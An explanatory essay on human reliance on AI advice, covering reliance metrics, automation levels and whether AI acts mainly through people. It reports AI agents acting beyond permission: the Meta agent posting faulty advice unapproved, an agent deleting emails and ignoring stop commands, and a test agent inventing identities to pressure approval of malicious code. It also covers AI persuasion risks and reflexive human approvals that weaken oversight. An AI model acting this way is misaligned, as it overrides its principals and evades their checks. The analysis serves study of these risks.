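# Human reliance on AI, and the claim that AI today acts mainly by influencing people

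## Basic terms: advice, reliance and direct action

Human reliance on AI means acting on what an artificial intelligence system produces, such as an answer, a judgment or a draft. Reliance matters to the broader claim that AI today affects the world mainly by influencing people and less by controlling machines. That claim means both that most AI output reaches a person before anything happens and that what the person then does depends on the output. The first part can be true without the second, as when a million people read an answer and ignore it.

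An AI has influence through people when its output changes the world because a person reads it and acts on it. For example, a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks whether to sign it. The chatbot replies that the rent is near the usual level for the area, the break clause is odd, and signing looks reasonable if the landlord will drop that clause. Nothing outside the screen changes until the tenant emails the landlord about the clause. The landlord refuses to drop it, and the tenant signs anyway, committing to a year of rent payments.

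Now suppose the landlord's company uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A manager tells it to correct the late-payment rule in the billing software. The agent changes the grace period from five days to fourteen, runs the tests and saves the file. Next month's late fees follow the new rule, though nobody read the changed line. This is direct action, in which an AI system changes software or physical equipment without a person carrying out the step.

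### Four stages of automation

Both cases involve the same kinds of work, divided differently between person and machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that a designer can hand to a machine: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In the lease case, the tenant supplied the document, the chatbot did most of the analysis and proposed an action, and the tenant decided what to do and did it. In the billing case, the manager set the goal and the software did the rest.

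The stages put both routes on a single scale, based on how far the machine gets before a person takes over. A search engine mostly gathers information, a summary adds analysis, and a recommendation helps choose the action. Any effect is influence through people as long as a person carries out the last stage, and direct action once the machine does. Moving along the scale also changes the work left to people, since automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, the tenant might once have read the twelve-page lease but has now read one page about it.

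Some arrangements fall between recommending and acting. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes five levels that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the lowest level, the person decides and acts alone. In "decision support", the system suggests and the person decides and acts, as the tenant did. In "consensual AI", the system decides and the person agrees. In "monitored AI", the system decides and acts and the person can only veto, while at the highest level the person does nothing.

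A coding agent that asks for approval before every edit belongs at the consensual level. Its edits are direct action, because software makes the change. But the person who approves an edit is also acting on an AI output, and that approval can go wrong in the same ways as the tenant's signature. If the person approves every edit without reading it, the agent is in effect fully automated, even though its settings are the same.

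### Trust, reliance and error

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

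The distinction matters in practice because questionnaires cost less than observing behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which makes it a poor substitute for observing what people do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), cites some earlier experiments that found a strong link between stated trust and behaviour and others in which the two diverged.

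Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. In a hypothetical example, a clerk at a tenants' advice office must mark lease clauses as lawful or unlawful, and consults an AI tool on 100 of them. The tool is right about 80.

| | Clerk accepts the answer | Clerk rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (80 clauses) | 76: appropriate acceptance | 4: under-reliance |
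| Tool wrong (20 clauses) | 14: over-reliance | 6: appropriate rejection |

The table applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The question of whether a clause is lawful usually has one, but the question of whether the tenant should take the flat may not. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, observes that researchers built the usual measures for classification tasks with fixed answers, which the output of generative AI often lacks. When there is no fixed answer, one can still ask whether the advice changed the decision, but one cannot always call following it an error.

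Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary information or one's own checking. It is a possible cause of over-reliance, which is an outcome, so a clerk who carefully checks a wrong answer and still accepts it has over-relied without showing the bias. *Cognitive surrender*, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny, also describes how a person arrives at an answer. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition of automation bias, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The idea grew out of studies in aviation and healthcare, including early experiments with cockpit aids. It covers two kinds of mistake: commission errors, where someone does something wrong because the aid advised it, and omission errors, where someone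 misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

Software that warns about dangerous prescriptions can lead to both commission and omission errors. In the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made commission errors by acting on some false alerts. They also made omission errors. When the software failed to give a warning, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group without the software. Omission errors are easy to overlook in the lease case, because if the chatbot leaves out an unlawful deposit clause and the tenant stops looking, its text may contain nothing wrong that anyone could point to afterwards.

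### What a follow rate can and cannot show

The follow rate is the share of cases in which a person adopts the AI's answer. The clerk accepted 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so his follow rate is 90%. His override rate, the share he rejected, is 10%. Both rates cover only the 100 clauses on which he consulted the tool. If he had 250 clauses to mark and handled the other 150 alone, his follow rate over all cases is 90 out of 250, or 36%. The two follow rates measure different things, so a follow rate is of little use unless its denominator is stated.

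The clerk's 90 per cent acceptance rate might reflect blind acceptance, but the rate alone can't show that. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on a correct acceptance rate, and the example shows why: how many answers the clerk should accept depends on how many are right. If the tool is right on 95 of the 100 clauses, his 10 rejections include at least five right answers, so he is too sceptical at least five times. If it is right on only 50, at least 40 of the 90 answers he accepted are wrong.

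The same follow rate can produce very different results, even when the AI's accuracy is fixed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven and the person follows it on seven, a follow rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven right answers and overrides the three errors, all ten decisions are right. If the person accepts all three errors and overrides three right answers, only four are. A person who cannot tell good recommendations from bad, and follows 70% of them at random, will be right 58% of the time on average: 49% from accepting right answers and 9% from overriding wrong ones. Following the AI every time would be better, at 70%.

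Schoeffer and colleagues also show that in yes-or-no decisions, a person can be more accurate than the AI only if their follow rate is above twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 80%. Anyone who follows it less often than that will be less accurate than the AI alone, however well they choose which advice to reject. The threshold rises as AI systems improve, so a high follow rate becomes necessary for good decisions, even though it can also be a sign of carelessness.

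We also need to know how accurate the person is without the tool. The clerk finished with 82 right answers, made up of the 76 he accepted and the 6 errors he caught. If he would have scored 64 working alone, the tool raised his score by 18, even though he accepted 14 of its 20 errors. If he would have scored 90 alone, it lowered his score by 8. The final score reveals little about the clerk, because the tool scores 80 by itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in job tests, where a candidate who only passes on the AI's output gets the AI's score. The paper calls the AI's success rate the "AI floor" and argues that testers must estimate it before using a question.

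Combining the table's two appropriate cells into one percentage does not solve the problem either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised this combined figure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

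### The person's first answer

Suppose the clerk who scores 64 alone writes down his own answer before he sees the tool's. His answer matches the tool's on 60 of the 100 clauses. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, those cases can't be used to measure influence, because he would have given the same answer without the tool. On the other 40 clauses, he switches to the tool's answer 30 times and keeps his own 10 times.

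The clerk's first answers also show which of his errors came from the tool's advice. Of the 14 wrong answers he accepted, 8 matched mistakes he had already made. In the other 6 cases, he was right at first and switched to the tool's wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues use the term over-reliance only for this second kind of case, and they measure reliance with two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. The clerk switched in 24 of 28 such cases, or 86%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer. The clerk did so in 6 of 12 cases, or 50%.

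In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received the AI's verdict without an explanation switched to right advice only about 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice about 72% of the time, so under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. But the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, whereas it was 86% accurate in ordinary testing. The rates therefore describe how people responded to an AI that was wrong unusually often.

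Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. Studies often find that people with AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little, but then trace most of the loss to AI errors that people accepted, which suggests the opposite. The clerk's 40 disagreements with the tool show how both can seem true. The tool was right on 28 of them, so a clerk who can't tell which 28 would do best to follow it on all 40, knowing that he would accept 12 errors. The table would still count those 12 as over-reliance.

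Their alternative defines the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own)

For the clerk this is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A person over-relies when the level is higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies when it is lower. Guo and colleagues then divide the lost accuracy into two parts. Suppose the rational decision-maker would get 90 answers right, or 88 if held to the clerk's 75%. The tool alone gets 80 right, so combining it with the clerk could add at most ten. The clerk loses two of those ten by following the tool too often or too rarely, and six by following it on the wrong clauses. Advice to "trust the AI less" could recover at most the first two.

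This is the better account of what a person should do, but it requires researchers to collect first answers and to model what a rational person could have inferred. Most researchers use a simpler measure. Thirteen of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis report over-reliance as agreement with wrong advice.

### Weight on advice

Many questions call for a number, and a person can then go part of the way towards the AI's figure. The standard measure is

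weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the tenant first thinks a fair rent is £1,000 a month, the chatbot suggests £1,400 and the tenant settles on £1,100, the weight is 100 / 400, or 0.25. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and one means adopting it outright. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. People occasionally move past the advice, which gives a weight above one. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports this in about 6% of cases, and researchers commonly record those values as one.

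People usually give advice less weight than their own view. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, and its definition of advice includes advice from algorithms as well as people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Giving advice half the weight is sensible when the two estimates are independent and of equal quality. Half is too little when the adviser is far more accurate and too much when the adviser is less accurate, so this measure, like the follow rate, has to be read alongside accuracy figures.

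An average weight can also hide how people use advice. A mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of two colours on a screen, over enough trials to examine each person separately, and found that simple averaging best described most of them.

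All of these experiments record a person's first answer, before the advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, argues for measures that do not depend on a first answer, because researchers cannot observe one in real conversations. The tenant's chat log would contain the lease, the question and the page of advice, but it would not show whether the tenant had already decided to sign, or that the tenant later signed.

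## The argument that AI acts mainly through people

The argument that AI acts mainly through people has no standard statement. Several authors defend parts of it, and a reconstruction from those parts runs as follows:

1. Most AI output goes to a person before anything else happens.
2. People often act on that output.
3. What they do varies with what the output says.
4. Therefore, AI's present effects on the world run mainly through people.

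Premise 3 is about what people would have done if the answer had been different. A follow rate alone can't support it, because it also counts people who would have done the same thing anyway.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises cover only AI's effects through people, while "mainly" compares those effects with the effects of direct action. The argument also needs to assume that direct action has smaller effects in total. Suppose people read a million AI answers in a day, and 5% of the answers lead the reader to do something they would not otherwise have done, with £20 at stake each time, or £1 million in total. On the same day, AI agents make 10,000 changes to software with £150 at stake in each, or £1.5 million in total. Direct action then has the larger effect, even though people read 99% of the output. If 10% of the answers had changed what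 readers did, the effect through people would have been larger, at £2 million.

### Oracles and self-fulfilling answers

AI's ability to act through people first drew attention as a problem in designing safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper, examined one proposed safeguard, an "oracle AI" that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Such an AI could do harm only through the people who read its answers. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) considered oracles strictly safer than unconfined systems but not particularly safe, because people could fall for traps or social engineering, or become dependent on the answers. Dependence is the most relevant of these dangers today because it requires neither hostile intent nor great intelligence from the AI.

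An oracle can also change the thing it was asked about. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) gives the example of a prediction that a stock will rise, which prompts investors to buy and so pushes up the price. The paper proposes a test for questions that avoid this problem. Let *R(o)* be the oracle's reward for output *o*, and let ∅ be a blank answer. A question is "top answer preserving" if

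arg max E(*R(o′)* | *o* = ∅) = arg max E(*R(o′)*)

The left side is the answer that would earn the highest expected reward if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the best answer when the oracle replies. "Will it rain tomorrow?" passes because the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but "Which bank will fail this month?" may not, since naming a bank could start a run on it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) analyses a way round the problem that works even for questions that fail the test. The operators switch at random between two modes. In one, people read the answer but the system gets no reward. In the other, the system gets a reward for accuracy but nobody reads the answer. The system therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and the means to do so. By contrast, developers who train a chatbot on its users' ratings reward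 answers that people have read.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a self-fulfilling prediction by a present-day system. In one experiment, 201 people repeatedly played a game based on Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either one box or two after an AI has predicted the choice. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, its accuracy rose as players adapted to it, although the AI had not improved. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. This is limited evidence about everyday advice, because in the usual version of the game the prediction determines how much money is in one of the boxes, so players have a financial reason to respond to it.

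### From superintelligence to ordinary advice

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, applied the concern to products that companies might soon sell. In one of its scenarios, an "assistant bot" gives correct answers on everyday matters that its user can check, so the user begins to trust it on matters they can't check. Eventually the user reads only the news summaries the assistant writes. The post gave a 30% chance that such a system would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, but called its figures "very made-up". Nobody in this scenario has to set out to build a persuader. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, likewise observe that AI systems may persuade people even when nobody designed them to.

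Shortly after leaving Google in May 2023, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that AI systems unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers", as Sara Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He was describing AI "much smarter than us", which would have learned manipulation from every novel and from Machiavelli. He claimed that such AI could cause a disaster through people even if it could not act directly. Hinton did not say that AI in 2023 acted mainly through people, and in the same talk he worried about robot soldiers and about AI that writes and runs its own programs.

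The historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2023 Economist essay, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, contrasts AI tools that already existed with the older fear of machines that kill or enslave people by physical means. Harari argues that law, money and religion consist largely of language, so a machine that produces language can affect them without a body. People might come to use one AI adviser as an "all-knowing oracle" in place of search engines, newspapers and advertisements.

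Most of the effects in the essay are forecasts, however. Its main actual case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari asks what else AI could induce people to do if it can lead someone to risk a job. It's a fair question, but one engineer's attachment to a chatbot is little evidence of how often ordinary users change their plans because of an answer. Harari later wrote a book on the subject, *Nexus* (2024).

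MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, give the idea a more practical form. By "character" they mean an AI system's stable dispositions, such as how honest or obedient it is. They ask readers to imagine AI systems as the closest advisers of Churchill in 1940 or of Gorbachev as the Soviet Union broke up. They also argue that a small effect on each user could add up to an enormous one over hundreds of millions of conversations. But they describe a future in which more capable systems take part in almost every important decision, and in many of their examples the AI acts directly. In one, an AI managing a company's logistics notices somebody buying the materials for a bioweapon, and either alerts the authorities or does nothing.

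*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note from the same organisation, Forethought, tried out current AI systems as advisers. In one invented case, a legislative aide asks which of a dozen health bills a senator should prioritise. One bill, on pandemic preparedness, would do a great deal of good but win few votes. The note's author wanted the AI to point this out and leave the choice to the aide, but a couple of the systems mentioned the bill's impact only in passing. In another case, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results. The systems mostly analysed the strategic situation without asking whether one person should be deciding alone. The author spent a few days on the work and compared the answers with a personal ideal, and no real decision was at stake. Still, the cases show how an adviser could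 affect a decision through what it emphasises and leaves out, without recommending anything false.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument in one respect and opposes it in another. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces human labour, people lose wages, then spending power, and then influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape policy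 and opinion.

The main danger on this account is that outcomes will stop depending on people, whereas an AI that has to persuade a minister still depends on what the minister decides. Kulveit and colleagues also describe AI systems selecting and interpreting the news and culture that people see, which is closer to Harari's argument, but their central mechanism is the replacement of people. They write that individual people still guide most economic activity today, and that algorithms have taken over only a small share of choices in areas such as trading and logistics. This fits the reconstructed conclusion, though they assert it without measuring it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

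### Three claims that need different evidence

The phrase "AI acts mainly through people" can express any of three claims:

- **The usage claim:** most use of AI is advisory, in the sense that a person receives the output before anything happens.
- **The consequence claim:** most of AI's effects on the world come about through what people do with its output.
- **The danger claim:** the greatest danger from AI comes through its influence on people.

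Hinton's remark is relevant to the danger claim, and Harari's essay mixes all three claims. None of the claims implies the others. For example, nearly all AI use could be advice about recipes and emails, and the worst accident of the decade could still come from one agent with access to a power grid.

Counting can test the usage claim, but the result depends on what one counts. Suppose one person asks a chatbot a question and another asks a coding agent to update a program, and the agent edits 400 files. Advice and direct action are equal if one counts requests, but direct action leads by 400 to one if one counts operations. The result also depends on which systems qualify as AI. A spam filter deletes messages without anyone reviewing its classifications first, so a count that includes spam filters and trading algorithms could differ greatly from a count of chatbot conversations. Evidence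 for the usage claim would have to cover many kinds of AI system and record whether a person came between the output and its effect.

The consequence claim is harder to test. The best evidence would come from experiments that give comparable people different answers and observe what they do, combined with an estimate of what was at stake, which is also needed to assess direct action. The claim would be weaker if most people did what they had already planned to do, or if a small number of agents made much larger changes than millions of conversations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists present-day harms from both influence and direct action, including recommender systems that radicalise social media users and coding agents that accidentally shut down cloud services. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition,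 people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

The consequence claim includes AI-generated drafts, code and images that people put to use, so it could be true even if AI were bad at changing minds. They give the example of courts, which they say are receiving floods of fake evidence generated by AI. Whoever submits a fake document may not have been persuaded of anything, and may have got exactly what they asked for. The effect still comes through a person, because a person read the output and filed it.

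The danger claim concerns rare and extreme outcomes, so figures on everyday use are poor evidence for it. It depends more on how far AI can move people against their own interests, and how much harm AI could do without acting through people. *Risks from AI persuasion* puts the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the threat from standard alignment failure, in which an AI seeks power for goals that its makers did not intend. The post gives several reasons to doubt the threat from persuasion. Evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. But the post also notes that human persuaders have limited time. A spouse probably has more influence than a canvasser, and an AI companion could spend as many hours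 with each of a million people as a spouse does with one.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises two further possibilities, that AI might not improve on the most persuasive messages people can write and that messages for opposing sides might cancel out. The first looks less likely after experiments described by Import AI (2026), in which AI systems were more persuasive than elite human debaters in text conversations about British policy. The experiments didn't test whether opposing messages cancel out, because each participant talked to only one persuader.

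### "The person still chooses"

According to this objection, an AI system is a tool, and the person who uses it is the one who brings about whatever follows from its answer. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues against Harari, who said in an interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and reflect on its own conduct, and that machines cannot currently do this.

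That may well be right about agency, and it is a good reason to hold people responsible for decisions they make with AI. But the reconstructed argument requires only that different outputs lead to different actions. If a map leaves out a bridge, walkers go the wrong way, even though the map has no intentions and they choose their route freely. Margaryan also warns that people may become dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them, which would hardly matter if tools had no effect on choices.

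The objection is more serious if it claims that people's own goals leave little for the AI to influence. MacAskill and Davidson raise a version of this objection to their own argument. Users who badly want something will ignore an AI's objections, reword the request or divide the task into harmless-looking parts. Competition also pushes companies to build systems that do what their customers want. If these pressures are strong enough, market forces and human priorities explain nearly everything that happens, and an AI's character makes only a marginal difference.

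They reply that people often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have weak opinions and no fixed way of thinking the question through, so several quite different answers would satisfy them. Companies also have some freedom, since Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably and all have users. The reply is convincing for open questions but much less so for fixed tasks. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, which leaves the AI little room to steer them. How much the output matters therefore depends on the mix of requests.

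### "All information influences people"

Newspapers, textbooks and road signs also change the world only when somebody reads them. The argument is true but trivial if it means only that the same holds for AI.

A few AI systems now advise a very large number of people. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which examines how people take subjective personal questions to chatbots, warns that this gives the providers disproportionate influence over values and judgments and makes people's decisions more alike. Relying on the same system can also lead people to make mistakes together, even if the average number of mistakes stays the same. If 1,000 tenants each ask a different friend about the same lease clause, and each friend has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 tenants will get bad advice. If they all ask one chatbot that has the same chance of error and gives everyone the same answer,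 there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get bad advice and a 90% chance that none do. The provider can also change the advice to all 1,000 with a single update.

The paper also compares chatbots with ancient oracles, whose ambiguous pronouncements people had to interpret. A chatbot's specific and confident answer leaves less to interpret. Newspapers can be confident too, but they don't answer an individual reader's personal questions, such as one about their marriage.

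Still, the objection is a useful reminder that the effect of an AI answer is the difference between what the person does and what they would have done with the source they'd have used instead. If the tenant would have found the same advice on a housing charity's website, the chatbot changed little except where the tenant read it.

### "Agents make it out of date"

The argument gained a wide audience in 2023, when the best-known AI products mostly produced text. AI agents now edit code, send messages and operate other software. In the summer of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed that their models had got past other companies' security during testing, according to Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

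This objection could show that the conclusion is false, because the conclusion is about AI today and agents are changing the facts it rests on. A defender can reply that agents also work through people. Ortutay reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with some safeguards switched off, an agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. People also review much of what agents produce before anyone uses it. But that review means little when people approve the work without reading it. How often that happens is an empirical question, which records of what agents do and how often people change or reject their work could settle.

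### The Meta incident of March 2026

A security failure at Meta, first reported by the technology news site The Information, involved both direct action by AI and influence on a person. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted a reply on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For about two hours, some Meta staff could see sensitive company and user data without permission.

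Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company said nobody had mishandled user data. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. It also reports that Meta's internal review found other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach, so neither the agent nor the employee was the whole cause.

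The agent acted directly when it posted the reply to the forum, since no person carried out that step. But the exposure came through a person, because the agent did not alter any permissions. An AI safety executive quoted in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* said that the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output".

Meta's spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". In the account quoted by Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), the spokesperson pointed out that a human could have given the same bad advice, and that the engineer who followed it could have avoided the breach by knowing better or making other checks. The reply was also labeled as coming from a bot, and the employee's own comment in the thread showed that they knew this.

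This is the "person still chooses" objection applied to a real case, and much of it is fair, since colleagues often give each other wrong technical advice. But according to the same account, a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. The reply was also meant only for the engineer who had asked for the analysis, who might have spotted the error or decided not to pass it on. By posting it publicly, the agent removed that check and showed the advice to someone who would use it. In this case, a label saying that the advice came from a machine was not enough to make someone check it.

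Public descriptions of the incident tend to omit either the agent's own action or the employee's role in carrying out its advice. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure to the agent's inaccurate advice and unapproved action, but leaves out the employee who followed the advice. Meta's statement does not count the unapproved post as an action. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* groups the case with two others in which agents acted more directly. In one, an agent deleted a Meta safety executive's emails despite her instructions and ignored her commands to stop, so the deletion did not depend on anyone believing the agent. In the other, code changes driven by an agent contributed to a 13-hour outage of an Amazon Web Services tool. Requiring approval before the agent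 could post might have prevented the data exposure at Meta, as might testing the advice before the employee followed it.

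## What AI is used for: counts of advice, drafting and direct action

AI companies keep detailed records of what their customers do, so the argument's first premise, that most AI output goes to a person before anything else happens, is the easiest to test. Uses of AI fall into four classes, according to what stands between the output and its effect:

1. A person reads the output and decides what to do, as the tenant did with the chatbot's page about the lease.
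2. A person approves an action that the AI has drafted, such as an email or a command.
3. An agent acts in software without waiting for approval, as in the billing case.
4. AI controls physical equipment, such as a car.

Cases where a person reads or approves AI output support the premise, because the output reaches a person first. Agents and machines that act alone count against it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish their figures under other headings, such as "doing" or "automation", which don't separate the two. OpenAI counts a request to translate a letter as "doing" and Anthropic counts it as "automation", even though the translation goes back to the person who asked for it.

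### Questions and drafts

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The two totals can't be added together because many people use both products and a monthly count includes people who open the app only once.

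A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). These figures count people rather than occasions, so someone who asked for advice once counts as much as someone who asks every night.

The best-known source on occasions of use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues. They randomly sampled 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025 by logged-in adults on consumer plans, as *What ChatGPT Users Want* explains. An automated classifier sorted the messages by what the user wanted. According to a summary by the United Nations University (UNU), 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to do a task, such as drafting a document, and 11% expressed thoughts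 or feelings without expecting any action. Among messages about work, 56% asked ChatGPT to do a task.

Most messages classed as "doing" were requests for drafting rather than direct action. The researchers' classifier gave a message this label if the user wanted output that could go into a production process, such as a written passage or code. In a chat window, a person still has to put that output into the process. Writing made up about 40% of work messages. In two-thirds of writing requests, users supplied the text and wanted ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate it. On these figures, nearly all consumer use of ChatGPT up to mid-2025 fits the premise that AI acts mainly by influencing people.

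OpenAI has since argued, in *From asking to doing* (2026), that the pattern is changing. It reports that doing is more than twice as common at work as outside it, where asking is still the largest category. The company describes this as a move "beyond answers and into action", but its examples of doing are editing, coding and analysis, which again can produce drafts for a person to use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, also leaves out the customers most likely to hand over real actions, because it excludes business accounts and the company's agent, Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

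Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) classified what each conversation produced, both in ordinary chat and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%, all three of which are meant to be read. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

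The index also separates delegated from collaborative use. In delegated use, which Anthropic calls automation, the user gives Claude a task and contributes little or nothing more, apart from requests for changes such as "make it more casual". Anthropic reported in September 2025 that about half of uses on its chat site were delegated, compared with 77% of business uses through its API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that collaborative use on both the chat site and the API was slightly higher in February 2026 than three months earlier.

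A high delegated share does not refute the claim that AI acts mainly by influencing people, because it measures how much work people hand over, not whether anyone sees the result. Anthropic's 77% figure for API use is more of a problem for the claim, because a program can put the AI's answer straight into a database or an email to a customer without any employee reading it. The figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

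Delegation reduces the number of chances a person has to change the output. In the June data, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges, while a typical session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. In both cases, the writer receives the post before it goes online.

### Approving an agent's steps

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before each action, such as running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving requests by reflex. But it did not measure whether they had read the requests, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were harmless.

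Two other findings make it more likely that users were approving requests by reflex. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, so they scrutinized the same product much more when it asked bigger questions less often. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

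The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that people review badly, since it was about to replace their approvals with an automated check. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The programmer Simon Willison doubted other parts of the announcement but accepted this one, writing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe.

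When a person approves every command unread, whether it lists files or deletes them, the result depends only on what the agent proposed. A count of human approvals would still include this case as support for the claim that AI acts mainly by influencing people, because a person formally stands between the output and its effect. Approval protects against bad commands only to the extent that people reject them more often than good ones. If an agent proposes 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, a reviewer who does as well as the average tester will stop one or two of the ten. At the testers' rate late in their sessions, the reviewer would stop an average of 0.5. The dangerous commands that get through are also recorded as approved by a person.

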